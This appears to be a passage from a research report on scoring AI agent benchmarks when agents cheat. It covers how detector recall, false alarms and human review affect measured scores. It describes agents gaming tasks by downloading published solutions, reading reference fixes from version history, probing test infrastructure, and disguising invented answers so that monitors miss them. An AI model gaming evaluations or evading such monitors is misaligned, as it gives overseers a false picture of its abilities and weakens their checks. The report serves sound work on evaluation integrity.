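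| Model | Cheats as failures | Cheats as successes | Cheats discarded | Clean, standard instructions | Clean, severe instructions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35% | 83% | 100% | 87% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65% | 83% | 83% | 74% | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9% | 43% | 20% | 39% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9% | 13% | 18% | 9% | 9% |
| All 22 models | 26% | 42% | 39% | 36% | 34% |

No single way of scoring cheated attempts is right for every model. Counting them as failures gives about the right score for Claude Haiku 4.5, which never managed more than two clean solves, but far too low a score for GPT-5.4. For all the models together, the results under stricter instructions lie between s and s + c. If none of the cheated failures would have become passes, these results imply that the models could have earned between half and two thirds of their cheated passes honestly. Claude Opus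 4.8 scored 87% under the stricter instructions, slightly above its s + c of 83%. The difference is one puzzle, which could be due to chance or to the model honestly solving puzzles on which it had previously cheated and failed.

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a "Mislead gap" as the score an agent gets through a shortcut minus its score on the same task without the shortcut. For Claude Opus 4.8's totals under the standard instructions, the gap is about zero (19 passes against 20). The original pass rate was therefore close to what the model could do, even though it had cheated in most of its passes. Shao and colleagues found gaps of 0.45 to 1.00, where 1 is full credit, in their own paired comparisons on other benchmarks, so the shortcut accounted for about half of the score or more in those cases.

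Two Cybench transcripts show why the same label can mean different things. On a puzzle called "sop", Claude Opus 4.8 worked on a program for about 37 messages, remarked that the analysis was getting deep and that this was a known competition puzzle, and downloaded the organisers' solutions. It gave up so early that the transcript gives little evidence of whether it could have finished. On "locktalk", Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked honestly for 200 messages before it searched, and the solution it found contained a trick it had not discovered, a doubled slash in a web address. Kouremetis and colleagues conclude that the model could not solve this puzzle on its own. That is fair for this attempt, but another attempt might have gone differently.

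Whether a cheated pass should count as a failure depends on the puzzle as well as the model. On the puzzles "failproof", "robust-cbc" and "partial-tenacity", the models had a total of 20 cheated passes when no rule forbade cheating. They produced only one clean solve in 129 attempts under the stricter instructions, so counting those 20 passes as failures was almost certainly right. Another puzzle, "diffecient", had 14 cheated passes and no clean ones at first, but models solved it cleanly six times after being told not to cheat.

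### Running the test again

The table suggests a remedy, which is to let the system try again with clearer instructions or with the shortcut removed. Shao and colleagues likewise say that calculating their gap requires a comparison score, which can come from a paired rerun, a test without the shortcut or a defensible estimate of honest performance. Without a comparison score, an auditor can establish that an agent used a shortcut but not how much the shortcut raised its score.

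Evaluators should count the result of the second run whatever it is. If they repeat a task until the agent does not cheat and keep only that attempt, they are again discarding cheats, which distorts the score in the same way.

Instructions can also affect honest work. Claude Opus 4.8 did not cheat at all under the severe instructions, but its clean solves fell from 20 to 14, a larger drop than the difference of about four puzzles that Kouremetis and colleagues attribute to chance. One possible reason is that the severe instructions banned commands that read flag files, which agents legitimately send to the target server in some puzzles. Across all the models, the two sets of instructions gave similar clean solve rates, so the drop may be peculiar to this model or due to an unusually unlucky run. Either way, the second run still leaves Claude Opus 4.8's honest success rate uncertain, at somewhere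 around 61% to 87%.

Clearer wording may also raise a score for reasons unrelated to cheating. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) lists ambiguous task definitions and rigid scoring among the common reasons that evaluations underestimate ability. An evaluator who fixes an ambiguous task and bans a shortcut at the same time can't tell how much of the improvement came from each change.

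Some tasks need repair rather than a better prompt. AISI describes a hacking task it had accidentally made impossible. The model it was testing ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. Honest work could not have solved the task, so the attempt is no evidence about the model's skill at the intended task, however evaluators score it.

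Repairing an environment can change what the test measures. Cutting off the web would have prevented most of the baseline cheating on Cybench, but it would also have taken away documentation that agents were allowed to read, so the score would have measured how well they work offline. Replacing tasks has a similar effect. When METR (2026) updated its task suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time for time horizons since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thought the new suite was better and worth a "slight change in the quantity being estimated".

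Other shortcuts are beyond the evaluator's control. Shao and colleagues audited a task that asked for an efficient sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any list of a given length in order. The agent submitted a published design with 60 comparisons, showed no sign of having searched for one itself, and received full credit. If the model remembered the design from its training, cutting off its internet access would not prevent this. The evaluator would need a problem with no published answer.

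A second run also takes time, and AISI warns that outside evaluators may be under pressure to work quickly. Agents may also cheat again, since Roth and colleagues found that explicitly forbidding cheating reduced it in all five models they tested but did not end it. On Cybench, the severe instructions reduced the gap between s and s + c from 15.4 percentage points to 2.2. Evaluators could measure the remaining gap only because they had checked the new transcripts for cheating as carefully as the old ones.

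## How much recall an average score needs

Rerunning a test with clearer rules reduces cheating but rarely ends it, and a detector will miss some of what remains. Each cheated pass it misses still counts in the score as a legitimate pass. The number of misses evaluators can tolerate depends on how often the system passes by cheating and how large an error the reader will accept.

Suppose the evaluators want the clean solve rate (s) and count every flagged pass as a failure. Suppose also that their detector never flags an honest attempt; false alarms require a separate calculation.

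### The error that missed cheats leave

The detector flags a share r of the cheated passes and misses the remaining 1 − r. The flagged passes become failures. The missed ones, which make up c(1 − r) of all attempts, still count as passes, so

reported score = s + c(1 − r).

The score is therefore too high by c(1 − r). In the earlier example, 300 of 1,000 attempts pass cleanly and 60 pass by cheating. A detector that flags 54 of the 60 leaves six in the score, making it 30.6% instead of 30%.

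To keep the error within the tolerance ε, the evaluators need c(1 − r) ≤ ε. Dividing by c and rearranging gives

r ≥ 1 − ε/c.

With a tolerance of one percentage point, the example requires a recall of 1 − 1/6, or 83%. If c is no larger than ε, the required recall is zero. The evaluators could then leave every cheated pass in the score and stay within the tolerance, but they would need a reason to believe c is that small.

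| Cheated-pass rate (c) | Recall needed, 1-point tolerance | 2-point tolerance | 5-point tolerance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | none | none | none |
| 5% | 80% | 60% | none |
| 15% | 93% | 87% | 67% |
| 50% | 98% | 96% | 90% |

Raising recall from 93% to 98% cuts the share of cheated passes that a detector misses from 7% to 2%. For a fixed tolerance, the share it may miss is inversely proportional to how common cheating is.

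In the Cybench experiment by Kouremetis and colleagues, the 22 models together had an s of 26.1% and a c of 15.4% when no rule forbade cheating. The required recall is about 94% for a tolerance of one point, 87% for two points and 68% for five. One point is about five of the 506 attempts, so at these tolerances the detector can miss about five, ten or 25 of the 78 cheated passes.

Stricter instructions greatly reduce the recall needed. For a two-point tolerance, it falls from 87% to 68% under the standard instructions and to 8% under the severe ones. An evaluator with a mediocre detector may therefore gain more from rewriting the prompt than from improving the detector. But the detector's recall could also change, because the severe instructions shifted cheating from web searches towards probing the test infrastructure, and a detector may be better at finding one than the other.

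Evaluators don't know c before they run a detector, but it can't be larger than the raw pass rate, which they do know. On Cybench the raw pass rate was 41.5%, so a recall of 98% would have guaranteed an error below one point, however many of the passes involved cheating. A recall of 88% would have guaranteed an error below five points.

### When the error is a share of the score

An error of two points matters little if a system honestly solves 60% of the tasks, but it doubles the score of one that solves 2%. Some readers will therefore care more about relative inflation, which is the error divided by the clean solve rate. Keeping it within a fraction g means that c(1 − r)/s ≤ g, so

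r ≥ 1 − g·s/c.

The next table applies this formula to the Cybench baseline with g = 10%, alongside the requirement for a fixed tolerance of two points.

| Model | Clean passes | Cheated passes | Recall for at most 10% inflation | Recall for an error of at most 2 points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 4 | 62.5% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 8 | 86% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 11 | 93% | 96% |
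| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 8 | 97.5% | 94% |
| All 22 models | 132 | 78 | 83% | 87% |

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 each had eight cheated passes in 23 attempts, so a fixed tolerance requires the same recall for both. A relative tolerance requires much higher recall for GPT-5.4 because it had only two clean passes, so each missed cheat inflates its score by a larger proportion. Under a relative tolerance, the required recall rises as a system's honest performance falls. It reaches 100% for a system with no clean passes, because even one missed cheat would credit the system with an ability it never showed.

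Both formulas limit the average error over many runs, but the error in a single short run can be larger. Missing one of GPT-5.4's eight cheated passes would raise its score by 50%, from two passes to three. If misses are independent, a detector with 97.5% recall would still miss at least one of the eight in nearly one run out of five. It would need 99.4% recall to have a 95% chance of catching all eight.

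Cheated passes can be an even larger share of the total than they were on Cybench. For *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), Luo, Luu and colleagues at the AI data company Scale AI audited 3,810 passing attempts on five benchmarks. They call the share of passes that agents had not earned the "integrity gap". An audit of passes alone doesn't provide s or c, but the relative formula uses only their ratio. If a share u of passes involves cheating, then s/c = (1 − u)/u.

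In many of the confirmed cheats on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, the agent found the reference solution in the project's version history. The table applies the relative formula to the reported rates.

| Model | Passed tasks with confirmed cheating | Recall for at most 10% inflation | Inflation left by 90% recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 of 49 (24%) | 69% | 3% |
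| Claude Fable 5 | 36 of 49 (73%) | 96% | 28% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4 of 36 (11%) | 20% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71 of 104 (68%) | 95% | 22% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 96 (0%) | none | 0% |

These requirements are approximate because Luo and colleagues counted a task as cheated if any passing attempt on it involved cheating, compared models only on tasks that all of them had passed, and did not give every model the same access to the version history or the internet. Still, the differences between models are large enough that a detector can be good enough for one model but inadequate for the version before it. For example, a recall of 90% would be ample for Claude Fable 5.1 but would leave Claude Fable 5's score inflated by more than a quarter.

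### Comparing two models

If the reader only wants to know which of two models is better, the errors partly cancel. Two models that pass by cheating equally often both gain c(1 − r), and the difference between their scores stays the same. The order can change when the weaker model cheats more. If model A has the higher clean solve rate, it stays ahead as long as

(c_B − c_A)(1 − r) < s_A − s_B.

In the Cybench baseline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 10 clean passes and 4 cheated ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 had 8 clean and 11 cheated. Opus leads 19 to 14 if all passes count. Removing the cheated passes that a detector catches puts Sonnet ahead only if recall is above 71%. A gap of two clean passes could easily be due to chance, so this is no evidence that Sonnet is the stronger model. But the example shows that evaluators may need a fairly good detector even for a rough ranking. The 71% figure assumes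 that recall is the same for both models, which may be wrong if one of them cheats in ways that are harder to spot.

### Why more attempts do not help

A larger sample does not average out missed cheats. If the system keeps cheating at the same rate, each new batch of attempts adds more of them, and c(1 − r) stays the same. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI evaluators, recommends several trials per test item to reduce uncertainty, which is good advice for random variation but does not correct this error.

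If a detector with 80% recall had checked the Cybench baseline, the cheats it missed would have added 3.1 points to the true clean solve rate of 26.1%. The table shows what would happen with more attempts.

| Attempts | Expected score | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| 506 | 29.2% | 25.2% to 33.1% |
| 5,060 | 29.2% | 27.9% to 30.4% |
| 50,600 | 29.2% | 28.8% to 29.6% |

The interval for 506 attempts contains the true value, but the narrower ones exclude it. Collecting more data has made the evaluators more confident in a wrong answer. (The intervals treat attempts as independent. Repeated attempts at the same puzzles tend to have similar results, so the real intervals would be somewhat wider.)

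Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive a more general formula for language models that grade answers. Let θ be the true success rate, q₁ the chance that the judge accepts a correct answer and q₀ the chance that it rejects an incorrect one. Then

expected score = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀).

The number of answers does not appear in the formula. The error from missed cheats is the special case in which a "correct answer" is a clean pass (θ = s) and the evaluators accept every clean pass (q₁ = 1). In the example with 80% recall, the evaluators wrongly accept about 4% of the attempts that were not clean passes, so q₀ is about 96%. Even at that accuracy, the score is three points too high.

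### Recall on the cheats that passed

In the error formula, r has to be recall on cheated passes rather than on all cheating attempts, because a failed attempt adds nothing to the score whether or not the detector catches it.

These two shares can differ widely. The Cybench baseline had 167 attempts with cheating, of which 78 passed and 89 failed. Suppose one detector flags all 89 failures and 45 of the passes, while another flags all 78 passes and 56 of the failures. Each catches 134 of the 167 cheating attempts, a recall of 80%, but the first leaves 33 cheated passes in the score, an error of 6.5 points, while the second leaves none.

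There are reasons to expect a difference, though it could go either way. CAISI told its reviewer models whether each attempt had succeeded and gave them a separate label for cheating that led directly to a success. For early versions of its detector, CAISI suggests asking reviewers to flag any successful solution that differs from the expected one. That check can only find cheats that passed, so it should raise recall on the cheats that affect the score.

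Other methods may be weakest on successful cheats. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) check whether each value in an agent's answer came from a command the agent ran, from its inputs or from text it typed by hand. They acknowledge that an agent can evade this check by inventing a value and having a script write it out, so that it looks computed. An agent that disguises a correct answer this way keeps its pass. In unclear cases, they count a run as cheating only if a model judge votes that way at least two of three times. They would rather miss a cheat than accuse an honest run, which is defensible but lowers recall.

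An evaluator who only needs an average score can save work by checking just the passes, which on Cybench would have meant 210 transcripts instead of 506. A study of how often agents try to cheat shouldn't take this shortcut, because it would miss failed attempts. In tests with *EvilGenie* (2025), a programming benchmark for studying cheating, models sometimes cheated and still failed even the tests they could see.

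Evaluators should also measure recall on transcripts like the ones they intend to check. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko et al., 2026) tested language models as detectors on six collections of labelled examples. The four strongest models with complete results had a recall 25 to 28 points lower on the two collections of long tool-using transcripts than on the others. The collections also differed in their tasks and types of cheating, so transcript length may not be the cause. On Cybench, if evaluators believed their recall was 94% but it was really 25 points lower, at 69%, the error would be 4.8 points instead of 0.9.

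### Correcting the score for missed cheats

Evaluators who know their detector's recall can tolerate a lower one, because they can estimate how many cheats it missed. Let k be the share of all attempts that passed and were flagged. Since k = rc, the cheated-pass rate is k/r, and

s = raw pass rate − k/r.

With 80% recall on the Cybench baseline, k would be 12.3%. Dividing k by 0.8 gives c = 15.4%, and subtracting c from the raw pass rate of 41.5% gives the correct pass rate, 26.1%. Rogan and Gladen published the general version of this correction, which also allows for false alarms, in 1978.

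Recall, r, is hard to know, and misjudging it by ten points changes s far more when the detector is weak. If recall were really 80% and the evaluators thought it was 70% or 90%, they would calculate an s of 23.9% or 27.8%, an error of about two points. If recall were really 20% and they thought it was 10% or 30%, they would get 10.7% or 31.2%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is poor at telling the two classes apart.

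*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of model judges that monitor deployed customer-transaction agents, concludes that a reported rate of 0% cannot put any limit on the true rate without independent human checks. Dividing 0% by the recall still gives 0%, but a detector that cannot recognize a particular cheat would report 0% however common that cheat was.

In an example by Lee and colleagues, a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. Even with unlimited test data, evaluators need about 200 human-labelled answers to get a 95% interval less than 10 points wide.

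Evaluators who prefer not to correct the score can still use k to check whether their recall was good enough. The error is k(1 − r)/r, so keeping it within the tolerance requires

r ≥ k/(k + ε).

If flagged passes make up 10% of attempts and the tolerance is one point, recall must be at least 10/11, or about 91%. This is the same requirement as before, but stated using the share of flagged passes, which evaluators can observe.

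### Whether any evaluator has published a required rate

All these requirements are calculations, as no evaluator appears to have published a minimum recall for trusting an average score. Existing guidance covers how to check a detector and what to do with the cheats it finds. CAISI suggests finding and discarding cheating attempts by hand when they are rare, and having a model judge automatically mark them as failures when they are common. NAAIMES advises evaluators to validate model-based detectors against human labels on a representative sample.

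*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026), whose authors include staff of AISI, CAISI and METR, gives the most detailed advice. It recommends calculating precision and recall, and setting the detector's threshold by how many errors of each type the evaluators can tolerate. It also recommends a validation sample that contains both passes and failures, including transcripts the detector did not flag. Such a sample would let evaluators measure recall on cheated passes separately, as the error formula requires.

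A single minimum recall for every evaluation would be a poor standard. A recall of 80% leaves an error of one percentage point when 5% of attempts are cheated passes, and ten points when half are. Evaluators would help readers more by publishing their recall on cheated passes and the number of passes they flagged, so that readers could apply their own tolerance for error.

Anyone reporting a detector's recall would also need enough known cheated passes to support the figure. METR built its MALT collection because it had no reliably labelled transcripts for checking its monitors. A detector would have to catch eight out of eight known cheated passes to show with 95% confidence that its recall is at least 68%. It would have to catch 49 out of 49 to show at least 94%, and 119 out of 119 to show the 97.5% needed for GPT-5.4.

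## How many false alarms are affordable

Missed cheats make a score too high. Real detectors also flag some honest attempts, and these false alarms make the score too low if evaluators count every flagged pass as a failure.

### The full error

A detector with a false-positive rate of f wrongly flags a share f of the clean passes, which lowers the score by s·f. It also misses a share 1 − r of the cheated passes, which raises the score by c(1 − r). Together,

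reported score = s(1 − f) + c(1 − r),

error = c(1 − r) − s·f.

In this formula, f is the false-alarm rate on clean passes, because a wrongly flagged failure would have counted as a failure anyway. This rate can differ from the rate on all honest attempts. For example, CAISI suggests checking for successful solutions that differ from the expected one, and all of that check's false alarms fall on clean passes, especially inventive ones.

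The table applies one detector, with r = 0.85 and f = 0.05, to the three sets of instructions in the Cybench experiment and to an invented case in which a strong system rarely cheats.

| Evaluation | c | s | Added by misses (points) | Removed by false alarms (points) | Net error (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cybench, baseline | 15.4% | 26.1% | 2.3 | 1.3 | +1.0 |
| Cybench, standard | 6.2% | 36.0% | 0.9 | 1.8 | −0.9 |
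| Cybench, severe | 2.2% | 34.4% | 0.3 | 1.7 | −1.4 |
| Strong system, rare cheating | 0.3% | 50.0% | 0.05 | 2.5 | −2.5 |

The error changes direction as cheating becomes rarer, which can distort comparisons. The clean solve rate on Cybench rose by 8.3 points between the baseline and the severe instructions, but measured with this detector, the rise would be only 5.9 points.

False alarms outweigh misses whenever c/s is smaller than f/(1 − r). For this detector, f/(1 − r) is one third, so false alarms outweigh misses if fewer than a quarter of the passes involve cheating. In the last row, they outweigh misses so heavily that the score would be more accurate without the detector. Ignoring the cheating would leave the score 0.3 points too high, while using the detector makes it 2.5 points too low. Halving f would halve the detector's error, while perfect recall would barely change it.

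To keep the loss from false alarms within the tolerance, evaluators need

f ≤ ε/s.

If false alarms may lower a score by at most one point, the false-positive rate can be no higher than 3.8% for a system that honestly solves 26% of its tasks, 2% for one that solves 50%, and 1.1% for one that solves 90%. False alarms therefore affect capable systems most, because they have more honest passes that can be wrongly flagged.

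Evaluators who know both error rates can correct the score. If P is the raw pass rate and k is the share of all attempts that passed and were flagged, then

s = (rP − k)/(r − f).

This works less well for estimating how much cheating there was. In the last row of the table, evaluators who believed f was 4% when it was really 5% would get an s of 49.4%, close to the true value, but a cheated-pass rate of 0.9%, three times the true rate. If they believed f was 6%, they would calculate a cheated-pass rate below zero.

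### How a bad detector can give the right score

Missed cheating and false alarms can cancel out in the score. The Cybench baseline had 132 clean passes and 78 cheated ones. If a detector misses 39 of the cheated passes and wrongly flags 39 of the clean ones, it still accepts 132 passes, which gives the correct score of 26.1%. But its recall is only 50%, its false-positive rate is 30%, and 39 of the passes it accepts involve cheating.

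The detector's misses and false alarms no longer cancel out when the mix of passes changes. If this detector had the same error rates for every model, it would count about 5.4 clean passes for GPT-5.4 instead of 2, and about 12.6 for GPT-5.5 instead of 15. A close match between a detector's score and a hand-checked one is therefore poor evidence that the detector is good. Evaluators need to count misses and false alarms separately.

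### Why most flags are wrong when cheating is rare

People often judge what an alarm means by the test's accuracy and ignore how common the thing it detects is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who get wrong results far outnumber the sick.

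Axelsson applied the same reasoning to software that watches computer networks for break-ins. The example is a small network that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting about ten records, so one record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. If a detector caught every intrusion and had a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, 66% of its alarms would be real. Lowering its recall to 70% would reduce that only to 58%. But with a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, 98% of the alarms would be false even with perfect recall. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit what such a system can do more than missed intrusions do. Several detectors in the published tests had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times higher than the example required.

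Agents cheat far more often than once in 50,000 attempts, so evaluators can accept a much higher false-positive rate than would be acceptable on Axelsson's network. The base rate still matters a lot. The next table shows the flags that a detector with r = 0.9 and f = 0.05 would raise in 10,000 attempts.

| Base rate of cheating (p) | Real cheats flagged | Honest attempts flagged | Total flags | Precision | Flags per real cheat |
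|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 509 | 2% | 57 |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 585 | 15% | 6.5 |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 1,350 | 67% | 1.5 |
| 33% | 2,970 | 335 | 3,305 | 90% | 1.1 |

At a base rate of 1%, raising recall from 90% to 100% would increase precision only from 15% to 17%. Halving the false-positive rate instead would increase precision to 27%. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.9%.

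In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) had language models search transcripts for flaws in the tests themselves, such as answers left where an agent could find them, and compared the results with human labels. GPT-5.4 caught 74% of the broken tools and 70% of the exposed answers, with false-positive rates of 11% and 16% respectively. Yet only 16% of its flags for broken tools were correct, compared with 39% for exposed answers. These figures imply that about 3% of the transcripts contained a broken tool and about 13% an exposed answer. The human reviewers confirmed only ten cases of broken tools, so the 74% is a rough estimate, but low precision is expected for a rare flaw.

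### Paying for false alarms in reading time

Evaluators usually work in two stages to avoid deducting false alarms from the score. A sensitive screen selects suspicious transcripts, and people read them before anyone changes a score. If the readers recognise every false alarm, the error returns to c(1 − r), and each false alarm adds only reading time.

In the 1% example, reviewers have to read 585 transcripts to confirm 90 cheats. If each takes 15 minutes, that is 146 hours, 124 of them spent on honest attempts. Reading all 10,000 transcripts would take 2,500 hours.

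The affordable false-positive rate then depends on staff time. If reviewers can read at most a share v of all transcripts, they need

f ≤ (v − rp)/(1 − p).

A team with time to read 300 of the 10,000 transcripts could accept a false-positive rate of 2.1%. If 10% of the attempts involved cheating, the detector would catch 900 real cases, more than the team could read. The team might then do better to fix the test and run it again.

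An intermediate check, like the second look that Kouremetis and colleagues had their model judge take, can save labour. If such a check dismissed 80% of the false flags and 5% of the real ones, it would cut the 585 transcripts to about 185 and lower recall from 90% to 85.5%. This is worthwhile if reading time is scarce, but every extra filter can discard some real cheats.

### METR's checks on o3

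In its 2025 evaluation of o3, METR screened for cheating differently on two task suites. On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, METR inspected runs with unusually high scores by hand. This could not work on HCAST, METR's general task suite, because its scores cannot exceed 1 and are often only pass or fail. For HCAST, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the agent's output, point out any cheating and estimate how likely it was to be intentional.

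METR found that both screens had "a very high false-positive rate", so it used them only to choose a small set of runs for manual review. Cheating on HCAST was so rare that even a better monitor's flags would have needed manual review. At the 0.7% rate that METR found for o3 on HCAST, only about one in nine runs flagged by a detector with r = 0.9 and f = 0.05 would involve cheating.

The high-score screen found cheating in three RE-Bench task families. METR then read every o3 run in those families and found far more, because many attempts to cheat had failed and had not produced high scores. Reading every run made sense where cheating was so common. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run, so a screen would have saved no reading. But METR read every run only in families where the screen had already found cheating, so it could have missed a family in which every attempt to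 cheat failed.

METR compared the two screens on a set of RE-Bench runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). The screens found five real cases of cheating. Both caught two of them, the high-score screen alone caught one, and the monitor alone caught two. The monitor therefore caught two of the three cases that the high-score screen found, which suggests a recall of roughly two thirds if the screens miss cheats independently. Since the monitor found four cases in all, the total would be about six, including one that both screens missed. Five cases are too few for a firm estimate, and subtle cheats probably escape both screens, which would make the true total higher. METR warned that it might have significantly underestimated the amount of cheating. It called the monitor crude, and METR (2026) later reported improving the monitors it uses to catch cheating and deliberate underperformance.

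Reviewers can also limit their reading by setting a quota. In a pilot with OpenAI, METR built a classifier to look for cheating in o3's private reasoning, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past queries. OpenAI gave METR the 15 highest-scoring cases and ten chosen at random from the rest. METR read the flagged reasoning and confirmed that the classifier had identified real plans to cheat. The quota fixed the workload in advance, but ten random cases are too few to show how much the classifier missed. Even if none of the ten involved cheating, up to about a quarter of the remaining queries could have.

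### CAISI's rubric and stored labels

CAISI put more effort into making flags accurate and quick to check. It expanded its list of known cheats for each benchmark with examples of what to include and exclude, and added a category for anything else. Its three reviewer models must justify each detection and give the relevant message numbers, so a person can go straight to the suspicious passage.

CAISI began with reviewer models that flagged too much, because people could discard false alarms but could not catch kinds of cheating they were never shown. Where the models' verdicts differed, it looked for unclear rules and rewrote them. On hacking puzzles, the models had been marking intended solutions as cheating because puzzle designers hide flags in so many ways. Their reliability improved significantly once they were given the intended solution. CAISI kept the labels from human review so that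 it could test later versions of the detector without repeating the review. It has since contributed several of these practices to the guide by Dubois and colleagues, according to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

CAISI had people confirm every successful cheat it reported, which was worthwhile because successful cheats were rare. On the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, CAISI looked for agents that had solved a task by reading a newer version of the code. It found two cases among 2,490 attempts by five models. A detector for this cheat with a 5% false-positive rate would have added about 124 false alarms.

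CAISI averages the confidence scores of its reviewer models, which reduces the effect of one model's occasional mistakes. How evaluators combine models should depend on whether a person will check the result. In Mohl and colleagues' search for exposed answers, counting a transcript as flagged when either of two models flagged it gave a recall of 75% and a false-positive rate of 20%. Averaging the two models' grades and rounding down lowered recall to 39% and the false-positive rate to 4%. The first rule is better for screening transcripts before human review, while the second suits an automatic penalty on a capable system that rarely cheats, because false alarms would then do more damage than misses.

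### When the human reviewers are wrong

Human reviewers make mistakes too, especially on long technical transcripts. METR's reviewers found cheating easy to recognise when the model described its strategy, but otherwise they sometimes needed to know the task well and read the code closely. METR expects it might lose confidence in manual review as models improve. Mohl and colleagues report that their graders often had reasonable disagreements about what counted as a flaw, and may have missed some in long transcripts. To calculate how many transcripts to read, the researchers conservatively assumed that people would recognise only 80% of the flaws.

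Let h be the share of correctly flagged cheats that the reviewers confirm. A cheat now has to get past neither stage, so

overall recall = r·h.

If the reviewers wrongly clear 10% of the 90 flagged cheats, 81 remain and overall recall drops from 90% to 81%. The number of missed cheats almost doubles, from 10 to 19. On the Cybench baseline, the error from missed cheats would rise from 1.5 points to 2.9. Overall recall can't exceed h, the share of flagged cheats that reviewers uphold, however sensitive the screen is.

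Reviewers will also uphold some false alarms. If g is the share of false flags they wrongly confirm, the full error becomes

error = c(1 − rh) − s·f·g.

With h = 0.9 and g = 0.05, the reviewers in the 1% example would confirm 81 real cheats and about 25 false alarms. Even this imperfect review would raise precision from 15% to 77%.

The effect of human review on the score depends on how common cheating is. For the strong system that rarely cheats, a detector with r = 0.85 and f = 0.05 left the score 2.5 points too low, and this review would reduce the error to less than a tenth of a point. On the Cybench baseline, the same review would increase the error from 1.0 point to 3.6, because reviewers would mistakenly clear some real cheats and remove the false alarms that had partly offset the detector's misses. Evaluators who add human review to a test with frequent cheating therefore need a more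 sensitive screen or very accurate reviewers.

A more sensitive screen might lead reviewers to miss more of the real problems it flags. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, but studies of people who run power stations and other plants suggested that most would lose faith in a device well before half its alarms were false. If transcript reviewers react the same way, h will fall as precision does. Suppose evaluators lower the threshold in the 1% example, raising recall from 90% to 95% and the false-positive rate from 5% to 15%. The reviewers would face 1,580 flags, only 6% of them real. If fatigue reduced h from 0.9 to 0.8, overall recall would fall from 81% to 76%, even though reviewers would be reading nearly three times as much.

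Evaluators can measure h by adding transcripts that contain known cheats to the queue. Dubois and colleagues advise using several raters for subjective labels, and ideally hiding the detector's verdict from them. That advice applies to testing a detector, but in everyday review, hiding the verdict would also hide the message numbers that help people find the cheat. Mohl and colleagues let their graders see the models' output on the final test set, which probably helped them find flaws but may also have drawn them towards the models' opinions.

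Labeling errors also distort the measured false-positive rate. In its MALT collection, METR had people review 2,690 runs and presumed another 8,229 were benign without checking them thoroughly. It estimated that 6% of those unchecked runs were mislabeled. A perfect detector tested on them would seem to have a false-positive rate of about 6%, because every real cheat it found would count as a false alarm. METR reported its monitoring results only on the reviewed runs.

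Evaluators can look for cheats that the screen missed by reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts, but this only works well for common problems. Mohl and colleagues calculate that finding no flaws in about 75 human-read transcripts is enough to rule out a flaw rate of 5%. In the 1% example, the screen leaves ten cheats among 9,415 unflagged transcripts. Reviewers who never made a mistake would have to read about 2,400 of those transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one cheat.

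## When a few missed exploits change the result

Missed cheats leave an error of c(1 − r) in the average score, and each one adds little when the average covers many attempts. One missed cheat among the 506 baseline attempts on Cybench raises the overall score by 0.2 percentage points. But each model attempted only 23 puzzles, so the same missed cheat raises that model's score by 4.3 points.

The number of misses also varies by chance. If a detector with 90% recall misses each cheat independently, it has a 30% chance of missing two or more of Claude Opus 4.8's 11 cheated passes, which would add at least 8.7 points to the model's score.

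### Scores near a threshold

A few missed cheats matter most when the reader wants a yes-or-no answer. Suppose a rule applies to any model that solves at least half of the 23 puzzles, which means 12. The table shows how many missed cheats would bring each of four models to 12.

| Model (Cybench baseline) | Clean passes | Cheated passes | Misses to reach 12 | Chance of this at 90% recall | Recall that keeps the chance at 5% |
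|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 4 | already above | – | none |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 8 | 1 | 57% | 99.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 11 | 4 | 2% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 0% | none |

A model's distance from the threshold matters more than how much it cheated. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 had eight cheated passes each. If a detector missed all of GPT-5.4's, the model would still have only ten passes, so the result would be correct even without a detector. Claude Opus 4.7 is one pass short of the threshold, so missing just one would change the result, and even a very good detector would probably give the wrong answer.

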